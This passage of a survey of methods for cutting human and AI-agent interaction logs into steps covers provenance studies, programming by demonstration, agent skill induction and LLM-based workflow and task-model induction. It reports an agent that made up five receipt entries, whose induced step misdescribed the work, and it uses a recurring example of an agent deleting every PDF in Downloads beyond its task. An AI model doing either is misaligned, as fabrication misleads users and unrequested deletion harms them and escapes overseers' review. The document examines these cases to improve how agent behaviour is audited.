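Suppose Bob queries the financial data, splits it by sector, sorts it by price-to-earnings ratio and bookmarks the chart. These four actions form one trail. If he later restores the bookmark, filters the companies and adds to his notes, he creates a second trail that contains the first. So the grammar can represent a finding that builds on an earlier one, even if Bob did something else in between.

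Gotz and Zhou built this method into a web-based tool called HARVEST. In one example, a bookmark showed that news articles about England mentioned the bank Northern Rock more than any other bank in the same period. The trail showed that the user found this by following up a sudden rise in articles about England in September 2007. One analyst said in an interview that the actions matched what he or she thought of as individual steps. Gotz and Zhou offer this as early feedback and didn't measure how often the trails matched the analysts' own sub-tasks.

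The grammar works poorly when an analyst drops an idea without recording it. If Bob spends ten minutes checking whether banks are undervalued, decides that they aren't and writes nothing down, those ten minutes become part of the trail for his next bookmark, even if it concerns internet companies. The grammar also wouldn't produce a trail for the hotel booking, because the agent never takes notes or saves a bookmark. A designer could treat the payment as the end of a trail, but would have to decide that in advance.

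The choice of action types also affects the result. Gathani, Monadjemi and colleagues (2022) note in *A Grammar-Based Approach for Applying Visualization Taxonomies to Interaction Logs* that several research groups mapped their logs to a list of seven activities, such as "select", "filter" and "connect", while another group used Gotz and Zhou's list. Two programs could therefore label the same session differently before either divides it into steps.

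### How much people can recover from a log

*Recovering Reasoning Process From User Interactions* (Dou, Jeong and colleagues, 2009) tested how much of an analyst's thinking other people could work out from a log of the analyst's interactions. Ten financial analysts, with almost ten years' experience on average, spent 20 minutes looking for suspicious bank transfers in a visual tool called WireVis. The data contained 300 invented transactions, with nine suspicious cases planted among them. The analysts thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers used the recordings to write a reference account of each session.

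Four students then tried to reconstruct each session without the recordings. They knew WireVis but had no training in fraud detection. They viewed the logs in two displays, one showing a timeline of the analyst's operations and the other showing how long the analyst's investigation had included each transaction. The students identified the analyst's findings (decisions made after discovering something), strategies (the approaches that led to findings) and methods (the operations that carried out the strategies). For example, an analyst's strategy might be to look for transfers that mention both Mexico and pharmaceuticals, and the method might be to highlight those keywords and open the accounts.

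| | Share recovered | After counting false detections | With half credit for misread items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 79% | 76% | 82% |
| Strategies | 60% | 55% | 71% |
| Methods | 60% | 58% | 73% |

The figures in the second column are lower because the students sometimes reported things that hadn't happened. Those in the third are higher because the main grading was strict. A student who identified four of the five keywords an analyst was checking got no credit for that strategy.

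The 79% for findings is less impressive than it sounds, because a student got credit for noticing that the analyst had made a decision, without having to say whether the analyst thought the transfer was suspicious. In the hotel booking, this would be like noticing that the agent had decided something about the first hotel without knowing whether the agent had rejected it. The analysts also wrote their findings on paper, which left gaps in the log, and the students learned to look for these gaps and work backwards from them.

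Scores on methods fell sharply for two analysts who had been looking for spikes in a chart of transfers over time. The students couldn't see the chart, so they couldn't tell what had caught the analysts' attention. Dou and colleagues suggest linking the log to a video so that a reviewer could watch the parts that are hard to interpret.

The students' scores for findings and methods improved as they worked through the logs. Practice may explain this, but all four started with the first analyst and finished with the tenth, so the later sessions may have been easier. The study also had no comparison group that guessed without seeing the logs. The analysts were all looking for fraud with the same tool, so a student who knew this could probably have guessed some strategies correctly without the logs.

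### Splitting a session by topic

When analysts work with text, the documents they open also give clues to their intent. Mohseni, Pena and Ragan (2018), in *ProvThreads*, recorded 24 sessions in which people investigated a fictional intelligence case by reading, searching, linking and annotating documents. In the recordings, people often changed topic when they began looking for new evidence or followed up a discovery. ProvThreads divides each session at these changes of topic.

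The program first applies latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and treats each group as a topic. It gives every document its most probable topic, and every interaction takes the topic of the document or keyword involved. Suppose an analyst's nine interactions have these topics:

A A A B A B C C C

Placing a boundary at every change of topic would give five segments, three of them with only one interaction. But the analyst is moving back and forth between A and B, which suggests that she is trying to connect them. ProvThreads repeatedly merges topics that occur close together in this way. If it merges A and B, the first six interactions form one segment and the last three form another. A chart then shows each segment as a coloured line that rises with every interaction, next to a list of the topic's main words.

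This avoids some of the errors that come from splitting a single task into several topics. However, a document that is 51% about arms sales and 49% about a bank gets only the label for arms sales. ProvThreads would also show no boundary if an analyst changed her mind completely while reading the same documents. Mohseni and colleagues didn't test whether their segments matched the ones people would choose.

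### How people divide someone else's analysis

A later study, *Empirical Insights into Analytic Provenance Summarization* (Esmaeili, Suarez and colleagues, 2024), gives some idea of what people would choose. In it, 25 students each reviewed a recording of another person analysing fictional intelligence documents. The six recordings, each about 90 minutes long, covered three cases, with two analysts for each. The students could jump around in the video using a transcript of the analyst's spoken comments and operations. They summarised the session on as many index cards as they liked, one for each stage. The researchers excluded seven students whose cards had problems such as missing times.

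The other 18 used 8.7 cards on average, and seven was the most common number. The two who divided the session most finely used 15 and 19. The stages varied widely in length. After the researchers removed a few extreme values, about 41% lasted less than three minutes, and most of these came near the beginning or end of the session. A program that cut the session into equal parts would therefore be a poor match for how people divided it.

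The researchers used interviews, the cards and their times to work out why each student started a new card. They sorted the 218 reasons into four groups.

| Reason for starting a new card | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The data | 39% | The analyst finds three linked articles with a common suspect and looks into them |
| The approach | 27% | The analyst starts searching for a specific term |
| An operation in the tool | 20% | The analyst starts organising documents |
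| An insight | 13% | The analyst moves on to final conclusions |

Within the first group, the most common reason was an important discovery (23% of all reasons). A change of focus to another document or item accounted for 11%, and a shift to a quite different topic for only 5%. This suggests that a program like ProvThreads could miss many of the boundaries people want. It would probably catch some of them indirectly, because a discovery often leads to a search on a new topic.

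The students broadly agreed about what a summary should contain. Most mentioned the data and the analyst's operations and strategy on nearly every card. Operations became less prominent over the session, and insights became more prominent. Esmaeili and colleagues don't report whether students who watched the same recording put their boundaries in the same places, which a boundary measure such as WindowDiff could have shown. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the study how well a program could be expected to match any one person.

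The researchers argue that software could probably detect most boundaries in the first three groups, which make up 86% of the reasons, although subtle changes in approach would remain difficult to detect. This may be too optimistic, because the students could hear the analyst think aloud. If she says "that's the same man", they can tell that she has made a discovery, but a log might show only that she opened another article.

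Some programs already produce similar cards. *From Data Dump to Digestible Chunks* (2024) describes one that divides a session into segments and summarises the data and activity in each. Such summaries are easier to produce than explanations of the analyst's intent. About two-thirds of the important words and phrases on the students' cards referred to data or operations, which a log can record, while less than 3% gave a reason for what the analyst did.

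### Predicting the next click

Another way to infer an analyst's interests is to predict what she will click next. In *Learning and Anticipating Future Actions During Exploratory Data Analysis*, Wan, Garnett and Ottley (2018) did this for people exploring a map of reported crimes. They used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that an unobservable state produces the logged events. Here the hidden state is the user's attention, which consists of preferred values for features such as position and colour, and weights for how much each feature matters.

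The model assumes that attention changes slowly. For a numerical feature such as position, the next value is the current one plus a small random change:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + ε

An attribute such as colour keeps its value with probability ρ and otherwise switches to one of the other values, each equally likely. With five colours and ρ = 0.9, for instance, each of the other four has a probability of 0.025. After every click, the program updates its estimate of the user's attention and predicts which dots she is likely to choose next.

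In a simulated example, a user clicks several blue dots near the centre of a chart, and the program predicts more blue dots nearby. When the user then clicks a green dot in the same area, the program infers that position matters more than colour and predicts dots of several colours in a smaller area.

In the study with real users, the program's set of predictions included the next click 95% to 97% of the time, depending on the type of task. The program typically reached high accuracy after three clicks. These figures are hard to interpret without the size of the set, since a set containing every dot on the map would always include the next click.

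A good prediction also doesn't require knowing the user's purpose. Someone comparing burglary rates and someone looking for a safe place to live might click the same dots. The model could still help find boundaries. Wan and colleagues describe a version in which attention can either drift as before or jump to something new when a task ends. A jump would suggest a new segment but wouldn't explain why it began.

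### Provenance and language models

*From Interaction to Intent* (Holter and colleagues, 2026) infers users' objectives from provenance logs and concludes that low-level interactions can be a practical way to identify high-level intent. Language models may make this easier, partly because an analyst can type "has this rise happened before?" instead of adjusting a chart, which records her question in the log. Esmaeili and colleagues expect language models to help with summaries as well, but warn that the results can be too general or imprecise if nobody checks them.

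When a language model does the analysis itself, a person may have to follow many lines of investigation at once. *AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a display for this purpose. Each line of investigation starts from an explicit plan and produces small findings, which the user can trace to code, charts and other output. When that line of investigation is finished, the system combines the findings into a summary. Lines across the display show which data columns each plan and finding used.

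AdaLens avoids much of the segmentation problem because the plans already divide the work. People who tried it gave it an average of 87 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which is a good score, but the questionnaire doesn't measure whether the summaries were complete. A summary made from findings could easily omit an operation that produced none, such as deleting a file.

### What interaction logs can't show

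Reading leaves very little trace, so an analyst who opens a report and does nothing for two minutes may be studying it, writing on paper or talking to a colleague. Dou, Ribarsky and Chang (2010), in *Capturing reasoning process through user interaction*, distinguish between recording inside the visualization, through logs and saved states, and recording from outside it, with human observers, eye trackers or video. Outside recordings can narrow down the possibilities. Wu, Doroudian and Lu (2023), in *What User Behaviors Make the Differences During the Process of Visual Analytics?*, combined interactions with eye tracking and body movements in an immersive display of Covid-19 data, and could tell kinds of task apart with about 90% accuracy. But they had assigned the tasks themselves, and identifying a task, such as finding the highest value, doesn't explain why an analyst is doing it.

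Hypotheses that an analyst rejects are even harder to recover. She may rule one out by glancing at a chart already on the screen, which produces no event. If she filters the data to test it, the log contains the filter but not the result she expected, so a reader can't tell whether she confirmed the hypothesis or rejected it.

Asking analysts afterwards what they intended is an imperfect method. Lipford, Stukes and colleagues found in *Helping Users Recall Their Reasoning Process* that analysts remembered poorly how they had reached their discoveries. Notes written at the time are probably more reliable, but people tend to leave out the steps that seemed unimportant.

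A reviewer with an agent's trajectory could see the same spike in a chart that the agent saw, which Dou and colleagues' students couldn't do for human analysts. The reviewer still wouldn't know whether the spike was why the agent took its next action.

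## How are demonstrations split into steps that can be reused?

In programming by demonstration, a person performs a task on a computer and a system writes a program that repeats it. The simplest systems, macro recorders, replay the exact clicks and keystrokes, so they fail when an icon moves or the text changes. More capable systems try to infer which parts of a recording should stay the same next time and which should vary.

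The RPA methods search long recordings for routines that nobody pointed out. When a user instead demonstrates one task once or twice, this provides much less data, but the user can correct the result.

A step usually has to meet a stricter standard to be reusable than to be readable. A reader can understand "accept cookies, copy the name and price" even if the cookie pop-up appeared only once. But a program that repeats the step literally for every row of a table will look for the pop-up again on the second row and fail.

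### Copying two rows of a table

Suppose a user wants the name and price of every product in this web table.

| Row | Name | Stock | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Desk lamp | In stock | £20 |
| 2 | Office chair | In stock | £85 |
| 3 | Bookcase | Sold out | £60 |
| 4 | Filing cabinet | In stock | £110 |
| 5 | Footrest | In stock | £15 |

Her tool saves any cell she clicks. She accepts cookies (event 1), saves "Desk lamp" and "£20" (events 2 and 3), and saves "Office chair" and "£85" (events 4 and 5). The system has to find the loop body, the group of events to repeat. Several loop bodies fit the four events after the cookie click, and they predict different next events.

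| Candidate loop body | Fits two rows | Next cell | After she saves "Bookcase" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell, always moving the same distance | No | – | – |
| Name and price, then the next row | Yes | Bookcase | Kept |
| Name and price, then the next row in stock | Yes | Filing cabinet | Removed |
| The same four cells again | Yes | Desk lamp | Removed |
| Names and prices, two rows at a time | Yes | Bookcase | Kept |

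The third row settles the question about stock only because the bookcase in that row is sold out. The two remaining candidate loops behave identically until the end of the table, where the one that processes two rows per pass runs out of rows halfway through. Preferring the shorter loop avoids this problem.

### Detecting a loop from repeated actions

*EAGER* (Cypher, 1991) describes a program that watches for loops in a user's actions in HyperCard, an Apple application for building stacks of linked cards. Eager compares each new event with earlier ones. Two events are similar if they use the same command on objects that fit a regular pattern, such as Tuesday and Wednesday, or button 6 and button 7. Eager treats the first of two similar events as the start of the first pass through the loop, and the second as the start of the second pass. It then checks that each later event matches its counterpart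 in the first pass.

In the product table, "Office chair" matches "Desk lamp", so events 2 and 3 form the first pass. The cookie click came earlier and stays outside the loop. But if the pop-up had appeared between "Desk lamp" and "£20", the first pass would contain three events, and saving "£85" wouldn't match the cookie click. Eager would abandon that loop but might find another that starts with a price and continues with the next product's name. This loop would copy the remaining rows correctly, so a program can work even if its steps begin and end where few people would put them.

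Eager highlights the item it predicts the user will choose next. If the predictions look right, the user clicks an icon and Eager finishes the task. Cypher gave three repetitive tasks to each of seven people who knew nothing about the program. They carried out 17 of the 21 tasks correctly, and Eager detected the pattern in all 17, even when someone changed method between repetitions. Six people used Eager, but three of them clicked the icon as soon as it appeared, without following the highlighting. All seven were uncomfortable giving up control, so Cypher added backup copies and a mode that pauses before each action.

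Highlighting the next action also doesn't show where the loop will stop. Cypher gives the hypothetical example of a user who expects the program to delete the documents in one folder, but it deletes every document on the disk. Eager therefore stops at the end of the smallest structure it is working through, such as one stack of cards.

### Keeping every program that fits

Eager commits to one interpretation at a time. Lau, Wolfman and colleagues (2001), in *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra*, instead keep every program that fits the examples and discard those that later examples contradict. The set of surviving programs is a version space:

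VS = { h ∈ H : h(i) = o for every example (i, o) in D }

H is the set of functions the system can express, and D is the set of examples. In the text editor SMARTedit, an example's input i is the editor's state before an action, and its output o is the state afterwards. The state includes the text, cursor position, clipboard and selection. The resulting program is the same whether the user moved the cursor with the mouse or the arrow keys, and it leaves out typos she corrected while inserting text.

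One task used to illustrate SMARTedit is deleting all the comments from a web page's source code. After one demonstration, the first action could mean "move to row 4, column 21", "move forward 42 characters", "move to after the word 'sample'" or "move to the next comment". SMARTedit's top guess, with a probability of 36%, was to move to the next place after the letters "ample", partly because its designers had made five-character search strings the most likely. The correct place came second, at 26%. After the user chose it, SMARTedit removed the hypotheses that had predicted anything else, and on the third comment it gave the right move a probability of 93%.

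The "algebra" builds large version spaces from small ones. A union holds alternatives, such as moving the cursor or deleting text, and a join puts actions in sequence. If each of three actions has ten possible meanings and the choices are independent, the system can store 30 meanings instead of 1,000 complete programs.

SMARTedit also needs to know where each repetition starts. Lau and colleagues tried three interfaces, which require different amounts of help from the user.

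| What the user marks | What the system must infer | Growth in the number of action spaces |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end of each repetition | No boundaries | With the length of the loop |
| Start of the demonstration | Length of the loop | With the square of the number of recorded actions |
| Nothing | Start and length of the loop | With the cube of the number of recorded actions |

With no marks at all, making a recording ten times as long multiplies the number of action spaces by about a thousand. Lau and colleagues found the interface without marks less useful in practice, because any new action might start another program.

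The user's marks can also introduce errors. If she starts recording before she accepts cookies, the first repetition of the table task has three actions and the second has two. SMARTedit's basic program has a fixed number of actions and assumes that the examples contain no mistakes, so a web version built the same way would find no program that fits both repetitions.

SMARTedit learned 18 of 30 editing tasks from one or two repetitions. These results are somewhat flattering, because one of the researchers gave the demonstrations. One task had seven repetitions and needed six of them for training, which left only one to automate. Another needed 19 because the nineteenth was the first to distinguish between two competing programs. If that example had come earlier, three would have been enough.

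Six computer science students then tried seven tasks. All of them completed the first six, except for two who failed the fifth. The seventh required a nested loop (one loop inside another), and only one student completed it with one. The students had to tell SMARTedit when to leave the inner loop, but they assumed it would learn this itself. SMARTedit saved these beginners time over working by hand only when a task had more than about 15 repetitions. For two of its developers, the threshold was five repetitions on the one task they timed.

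### Scripts that people can read

A program is easier for a user to correct if she can read it. *CoScripter* (Leshed, Haber and colleagues, 2008) describes a browser tool from IBM that records each action as a line of English, such as "click the Search button". People can edit the lines, share them on a wiki and run them one at a time or all at once. If a line contains the word "you", the program pauses so the user can do that step herself, such as entering her password.

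CoScripter's steps are about as small as events, and the only larger group is the whole script. This is still enough to make some errors easy to spot. *The social scripting continuum* (Udell, 2007) describes a script for updating a Facebook status whose fourth line originally had the user click "Password" instead of "Login". A person following the instructions would probably have guessed what to do.

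CoScripter didn't require exact syntax, and it could guess wrong about what to click. When one user's script referred to a "Health" link that wasn't on the page, the program clicked a different link. If a script repeated a cookie click on every row, CoScripter could click the wrong thing in the same way. The user could move the cookie click to the start of the script, but CoScripter had no loops, so she would still need separate lines for every product.

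Of the 601 employees who tried CoScripter, 54 were still active users at the time of the study. Users had created 307 scripts, and 24% of these had been run by at least two people, so some scripts were useful to others. But making them general took work. One manager spent two to three hours on scripts intended for 7,000 colleagues. Of 23 former users who explained why the tool hadn't met their needs, ten mentioned unreliability and five wanted features such as parameters, loops and branches.

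### Finding loops in the page

A web page often shows repetition that a short demonstration lacks. In *Browser Record and Replay as a Building Block for End-User Web Automation*, Chasins, Barman and colleagues say that a scraping tool needs one part that records and replays interactions and another that finds lists and tables in a page. Rousillon, which Chasins, Mueller and Bodik introduced in 2018, uses both to infer nested loops from a single demonstration.

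Suppose each product also has its own page with customer reviews. The user saves "Desk lamp", opens its page, and saves the price and the first review. Rousillon finds that the name belongs to a list of products and the review to a list on the second page, and turns the recording into a program like this:

1. For each product, save the name, open its page and save the price.
2. For each review on that page, save the review beside the name and price.

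The second loop runs inside the first. No event in the demonstration repeats, so Eager would not have found either loop. The boundaries come from the lists instead. A click on a cookie notice before the first product can stay outside both loops because it doesn't belong to a list.

In a study by Chasins and her co-authors, 15 computer scientists wrote scrapers about eight times faster with Rousillon than with ordinary code. Rousillon is part of Helena, a wider project designed mainly for people who can't program. According to the dissertation *Democratizing Web Automation*, non-programmers wrote Helena programs in ten minutes for a task that programmers using other tools couldn't finish in an hour.

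Speed doesn't guarantee that a user will notice a wrong loop. *WebRobot* (2022), which describes a competing tool, reports that Helena sometimes generates wrong programs that are hard to correct with its built-in features. Krosnick and Oney point out that users can struggle to understand what a system has inferred, especially when it collects data across several pages, so they built a scraping tool that shows the sequence of pages visited and where each piece of data came from.

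### Asking the user what a step means

SUGILITE, a smartphone system that Li, Azaria and Myers presented in 2017, starts with a spoken request. If a user says "order a cappuccino" and the system can't yet do it, she demonstrates the task in a coffee shop's app. When she taps "Cappuccino", the match with her request suggests that the drink is a parameter, a value that can change between runs. The other drinks on the menu become possible values. The user's request labels the task before the system records any events, and the system uses that label to help determine what to generalise.

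A user's request doesn't explain every tap in her demonstration. If she chooses the first restaurant in a list, she might want the nearest, the cheapest or simply the first. When a demonstration is ambiguous, APPINITE, a 2018 successor, prompts her to explain her choice in her own words. PUMICE, from 2019, lets her give a rule such as "if it's hot, order an iced coffee" and then prompts her to explain how to tell whether it is hot. These questions interrupt her, but a one-sentence answer can clarify what might otherwise take many demonstrations.

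### Agents that reuse their own steps

AI agents can similarly learn from their own past runs. A stored procedure that an agent can reuse is often called a skill. In *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024), Wang, Mao and colleagues had a language model extract potentially reusable sub-routines, called workflows, from past trajectories. The model replaces details with placeholders, so "search for dry cat food" becomes "search for {product name}". The agent sees these workflows as text when it starts a new task, and can build on them. For example, it might use a workflow for finding a place on a map as part of a new one for finding the place's postcode.

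The language model decides which actions belong together here, so no separate algorithm places the boundaries. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of working websites, the workflows raised the success rate from 23.5% to 35.5%, a relative gain of 51%. This gain doesn't measure how well the model chose the boundaries. An agent reading a workflow can skip a line that doesn't apply, such as a click on a cookie banner, so a badly divided workflow may still help it.

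Stored programs are less forgiving, but an agent can test them. In *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (2025), by Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, the agent turns parts of a successful run into short programs, rewrites the run to use them, and executes it again. It keeps the programs only if the task still succeeds. On WebArena, the agent's success rate was 23.5% higher in relative terms than without skills, and 11.3% higher than with written workflows. It also needed fewer steps. The researchers credit the improvement mainly to the testing.

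In *SkillWeaver* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025), an agent explores a website without waiting for users' tasks, sets itself practice tasks, and turns successful attempts into programs that it then tests. The relative gain on WebArena was 31.8%, and skills written by a strong agent improved weaker agents' results by up to 54.3%. The three systems' gains aren't directly comparable because they started from different baselines. Newer models may also need less help from such skills.

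These tests can catch a repeated cookie click that stops the program, but not the deletion in the hotel booking, because the task still succeeds. If the hotel agent turned events 13 and 14 into a skill called "file confirmation", every later booking that used the skill would also empty the Downloads folder. If the log recorded the skill as a single call, the deletion would no longer appear as a separate event.

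## How do language models cut an agent's log into steps?

A language model can cut a log into steps by reading a description of each event and identifying where the purpose changes. It uses general knowledge of computer work, so it can process a single log without the repeated routines, labelled examples or word lists that earlier methods need.

The simplest approach is to put everything into one prompt, but this tends to produce very large steps. Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a list of the activities in a session and had it write all the goals and procedures at once. It produced an average of 3.8 goals per recording, and the recordings averaged 68 minutes. Two recent methods, workflow induction and Task Model Induction, divide the job into stages instead.

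### Cutting where the screen changes

Wang and colleagues developed workflow induction to compare people and agents. The first step is the tidying that cut people's recordings to an average of 981 actions. It needs no language model and doesn't consider the purpose of the actions.

The program then looks for boundaries by comparing each screenshot with the next, pixel by pixel. It calculates the mean squared error:

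MSE = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Here n is the number of pixels, and p and q are the values of the same pixel in the two screenshots. A large error, such as one caused by someone moving from a browser to a code editor, suggests a boundary between steps.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255. Scrolling down a page might change half the pixels by 100, which gives a mean squared error of 5,000. If an agent deletes a folder with a typed command, the new line of text might change only 1% of the pixels by 100, which gives an error of 100. The program could therefore propose a boundary at the scroll but not at the deletion.

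Wang and colleagues found that using screenshots alone split the log too finely, for example when someone zoomed in on a page. They therefore used a multimodal language model, which can read both images and text, to merge neighbouring segments with consistent screens, tools and goals. In their example, adjusting column widths, making a header bold and adding borders become one step, "apply formatting to data sheet". Merging only removes boundaries, so it can't restore one that the screenshot method missed.

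The published prompt for merging is narrower than this description. The model only has to identify the software at the front of two screens and say whether it is the same. Applied literally to the hotel booking, this would put events 1 to 12 in one step, because they all happen in the browser, and events 13 and 14 in another. The top level would no longer include "search", "compare" and "book" as steps.

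Details missing from a high-level label could still appear in the lower-level ones, because the method also builds a hierarchy. The model names small groups of actions, summarises those names into a name for a larger group, and repeats this until a name covers the whole task. Wang and colleagues found that summarising the lower-level goals made the higher-level ones more accurate. But if a lower-level label omits a detail, such as a deletion, the labels above it will probably omit it too.

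The level chosen can change the result of a comparison. Across all pairings of a person with an agent, about three-quarters of the top-level steps matched. One level down, agents' steps matched 34.9% of the time with people who had used programs for the same step, and 7.1% of the time with people who hadn't.

### How good are the induced workflows?

Wang and colleagues measured consistency, the share of steps whose actions fit their label, and modularity, the share of steps that are distinct from the ones next to them.

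| Logs | Consistency | Modularity |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.8% | 83.8% |
| Agents | 95.6% | 98.1% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 both built the workflows and judged them, so if it misread a screen while labelling a step, it could easily misread it again while checking. The researchers compared its judgments with people's and found fairly good agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.637 for consistency and 0.781 for modularity.

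However, the questions can be easy to pass even when the judge agrees with people. Under the published instructions, a step passes the consistency check if its actions attempt to make progress towards the goal, even if they fail, or if the judge receives no actions. The modularity check is supposed to catch steps that repeat their neighbours, but the prompt has the judge decide whether a step has a single focus, so two identical steps could both pass.

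The agents' higher scores may partly reflect easier material, since their recordings were much shorter. The researchers also had no direct access to the actions of two of the four agent set-ups, ChatGPT Agent and Manus, so they inferred those actions from the thoughts the agents displayed. A label can therefore fit the inferred actions in these logs simply because both reflect the agent's own account.

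This matters when an agent's account is wrong. One agent couldn't read scanned receipts, so it made up five entries and exported them to a spreadsheet. The induced step described creating a script to extract data from the receipts. Wang and colleagues report that induced steps often restated the user's instruction in this way, and suggest adapting the method to find mismatches between the instruction and the agent's actions.

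### Task Model Induction

Jiang and colleagues designed Task Model Induction for recordings that may contain several tasks. For each event, a model that can read images first receives the recorded operation and the screenshots from before and after it. The model writes down what the person did, to which item and in which application. It is told to describe the local operation, not the wider task, and to write "not sure" when a detail is unclear from the screen.

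A language model then cuts the log into steps at two levels. A semantic action is a run of events that together produce one meaningful change, such as revising the text of a consent form. An activity is a run of semantic actions with one local objective, such as requesting a change to a web page.

The model works backwards from the end of the log to find semantic actions, because later events often show what earlier ones achieved. When it reaches event 7 of the booking, in which the agent goes back, it has already processed what the agent did next, which was to open the second hotel.

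The model finds activities by working forwards through the log. An activity begins when the person takes up a new objective, and the model needs the earlier actions to identify the objective as new.

Both passes must put every item into exactly one group, so event 14 can't be dropped as noise, as a rare event can be in some of the process mining methods. A reader may still not see it, because the model is instructed to leave concrete commands and files out of the names of semantic actions unless they are essential. For example, "Delete every PDF in Downloads" could become "tidy up downloaded files".

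### Assigning activities to tasks

Next, the system goes through the activities in order and adds each one to an existing task or starts a new task. It keeps a short summary of each task and a few identifiers, such as the names of files, projects and people. It updates them as it goes, so it can recognise a task that resumes in another application or under another name. At the end of the log, it merges tasks that have the same objective.

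Here is one plausible result for the version of the booking in which the agent also fetches a rail invoice.

| Events | Activity | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Find hotels in Leeds | Hotel |
| Rail login | Sign in to the rail company's site | Rail invoice |
| 6–9 | Compare two hotels | Hotel |
| Rail download | Download last month's invoice | Rail invoice |
| 10–12 | Book a room | Hotel |
| 13–14 | File the confirmation | Hotel |

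The rail login belongs with the download because the instructions are to keep setup work with the result it serves. The rule about very small tasks is more worrying for a reviewer. In the final merge, the language model may absorb a small one-off task into a larger one nearby. Even if the system had made event 14 a separate activity, "clear PDFs from Downloads", and a separate task, the deletion could still end up in the hotel task.

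### Combining goals with the order of work

The final stage describes each task with two trees. A goal tree breaks the task into goals and subgoals, with the activities at the ends of its branches. A control-flow tree describes how the work was organised, using three constructs:

- a sequence, in which steps follow one another
- a "for each" loop, which repeats the same work for several named items
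- a "while" loop, which repeats work until a condition is met, such as a website passing its checks

There is no construct for choosing between alternatives, because a log contains only the alternative that the person took.

A "for each" loop needs at least two matching passes. In the booking, the system could write "for each of the two hotels, open its page". Reading the cancellation terms shouldn't be part of the loop, because the agent scrolled through the terms of only one hotel. An ordinary program checks formal rules, for example that every activity appears in the tree and that every "for each" loop lists its items, and sends violations back to the language model for repair.

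The system builds a goal tree and a control-flow tree separately, then reconciles them because they often place boundaries differently. It keeps any boundary that appears in both. If the goal tree splits up something that the control-flow tree treats as a loop, the system keeps the loop whole and puts the smaller goals inside it. If the control-flow tree contains only a plain sequence, the system uses the goal tree's boundaries.

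In the researchers' tests, evidence from the control-flow tree corrected the boundaries of 64.5% of the goals, while evidence from the goal tree corrected 21.9% of the control-flow tree's entries. The booking is mostly a plain sequence, so most of its steps would come from the goal tree.

### What the shuffled recordings test

Jiang and colleagues evaluated the system on 38 of the human recordings that Wang and colleagues had collected. When they shuffled pieces of these recordings together, the system's adjusted Rand index averaged 0.974. It fell slightly, from 0.980 with two pieces per task to 0.968 with four. On average, the system's count of the tasks in a log was off by about half a task.

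This score measures whether the system put activities in the right task, not whether it cut the activities in the right places. If it had merged "book" and "file" into one activity, the score could still be perfect, because both belong to the hotel task.

The shuffled logs also leave some difficult cases untested. Every task in a log was different, so the system never had to separate two hotel bookings for two colleagues. No event served two tasks at once, as a single login might. The pieces probably came from different people's computers, so account names, open tabs and screen layouts may have helped the system tell them apart.

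In the sample of labels that the researchers checked by hand, 25 of the system's errors came from treating the recording software's own activity as a task. Another 24 occurred when tasks shared a workspace, such as two data analyses in the same notebook.

### Are the descriptions accurate?

In a separate test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each step accurately described what happened and whether the system had chosen the right construct, such as a loop or a sequence. The table shows the pass rates each judge gave, with GPT-5.5's before the slash and Claude Sonnet 5's after it.

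| Method | Accurate descriptions | Right construct |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow induction | 30.3% / 68.6% | – |
| Single prompt | 23.4% / 47.8% | 52.7% / 78.3% |
| Task Model Induction, trees built together | 56.0% / 87.3% | 70.3% / 87.0% |
| Task Model Induction, full system | 74.9% / 87.8% | 88.5% / 91.8% |

Both judges preferred the full system to workflow induction, GPT-5.5 by about 45 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5 by 19.

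The third row is the coarser version of the system, whose fewer, broader goals did better on some checks. Its descriptions scored much worse than the full system's with GPT-5.5 as the judge, but almost the same with Claude Sonnet 5. The share of goals that passed all five checks was higher for the coarser version with GPT-5.5, but higher for the full system with Claude Sonnet 5, by 78.1% to 59.7%. It is therefore hard to say how much building the trees separately improves the quality of each entry, although the full system had more valid goals per session under both judges.

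Workflow induction's low scores seem to conflict with the 92.8% consistency that Wang and colleagues reported for people's logs. Jiang and colleagues used a different model to generate the workflows, but they also measured whether descriptions accurately summarised what happened, whereas consistency only requires a step's actions to attempt to reach its goal.

The comparison may also favour Task Model Induction. The judges worked from a list of activities, not the original recording. If that list came from the system's own first stage, as the paper's wording suggests, the judges couldn't notice errors in it. A method that cut the recording differently would also be at a disadvantage.

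The results also vary between runs, because the language models don't produce the same output every time. Over three further runs, GPT-5.5 judged an average of 69.1% of the full system's descriptions accurate, while Claude Sonnet 5 judged 90.1% accurate.

To trace the errors, the researchers analysed 1,535 judgments and examined 120 failures by hand. Activities that combined two intentions affected about 6% of goals, and these errors persist because no later stage cuts the activities again. Boundaries that the system misplaced while reconciling the trees affected about 12% of entries. Errors near the top of the goal tree also spread downwards. When a goal covered the wrong part of the log, 83% of the goals under it failed, compared with 24% elsewhere.

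### Do better steps make better skills?

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the steps could help an agent with new tasks. For each of 20 families of similar tasks, they wrote a skill from one successful demonstration and had GPT-5 mini attempt other tasks from the same family.

With skills based on Task Model Induction, the agent solved 18.57% of the new tasks. With the better of the two alternatives, the raw demonstration and a workflow summary, it solved 14.29%. This is a relative improvement of 30%, but the absolute numbers are small. The percentages are consistent with a set of 70 new tasks, in which case the difference would be three tasks.

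Without any skill, the agent solved 8.57% of tasks. Skills written by experts raised this only to 10.00%, even though they scored highest for covering what the task required. So a description that a knowledgeable reader would consider complete may not be the one that helps an agent most.

### When the agent works through commands

Most of this evidence about cutting comes from recordings of people. For coding agents, Jiang and colleagues skip the stages of interpreting events and cutting them into activities. They treat each tool call, such as running a command or reading a file, and its result as one activity. They reason that a tool call already has a meaning that a mouse click lacks. Their system discards messages that contain only the agent's reasoning.

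Converting 195 runs this way produced an average of 48.5 activities per run. On the 74 successful runs, the tasks the system found matched the assigned task 93.24% of the time according to GPT-5.5 and 98.65% according to Claude Sonnet 5. These match rates show that the system can usually identify what the agent was working on, but they don't measure how well it divides the work into steps.

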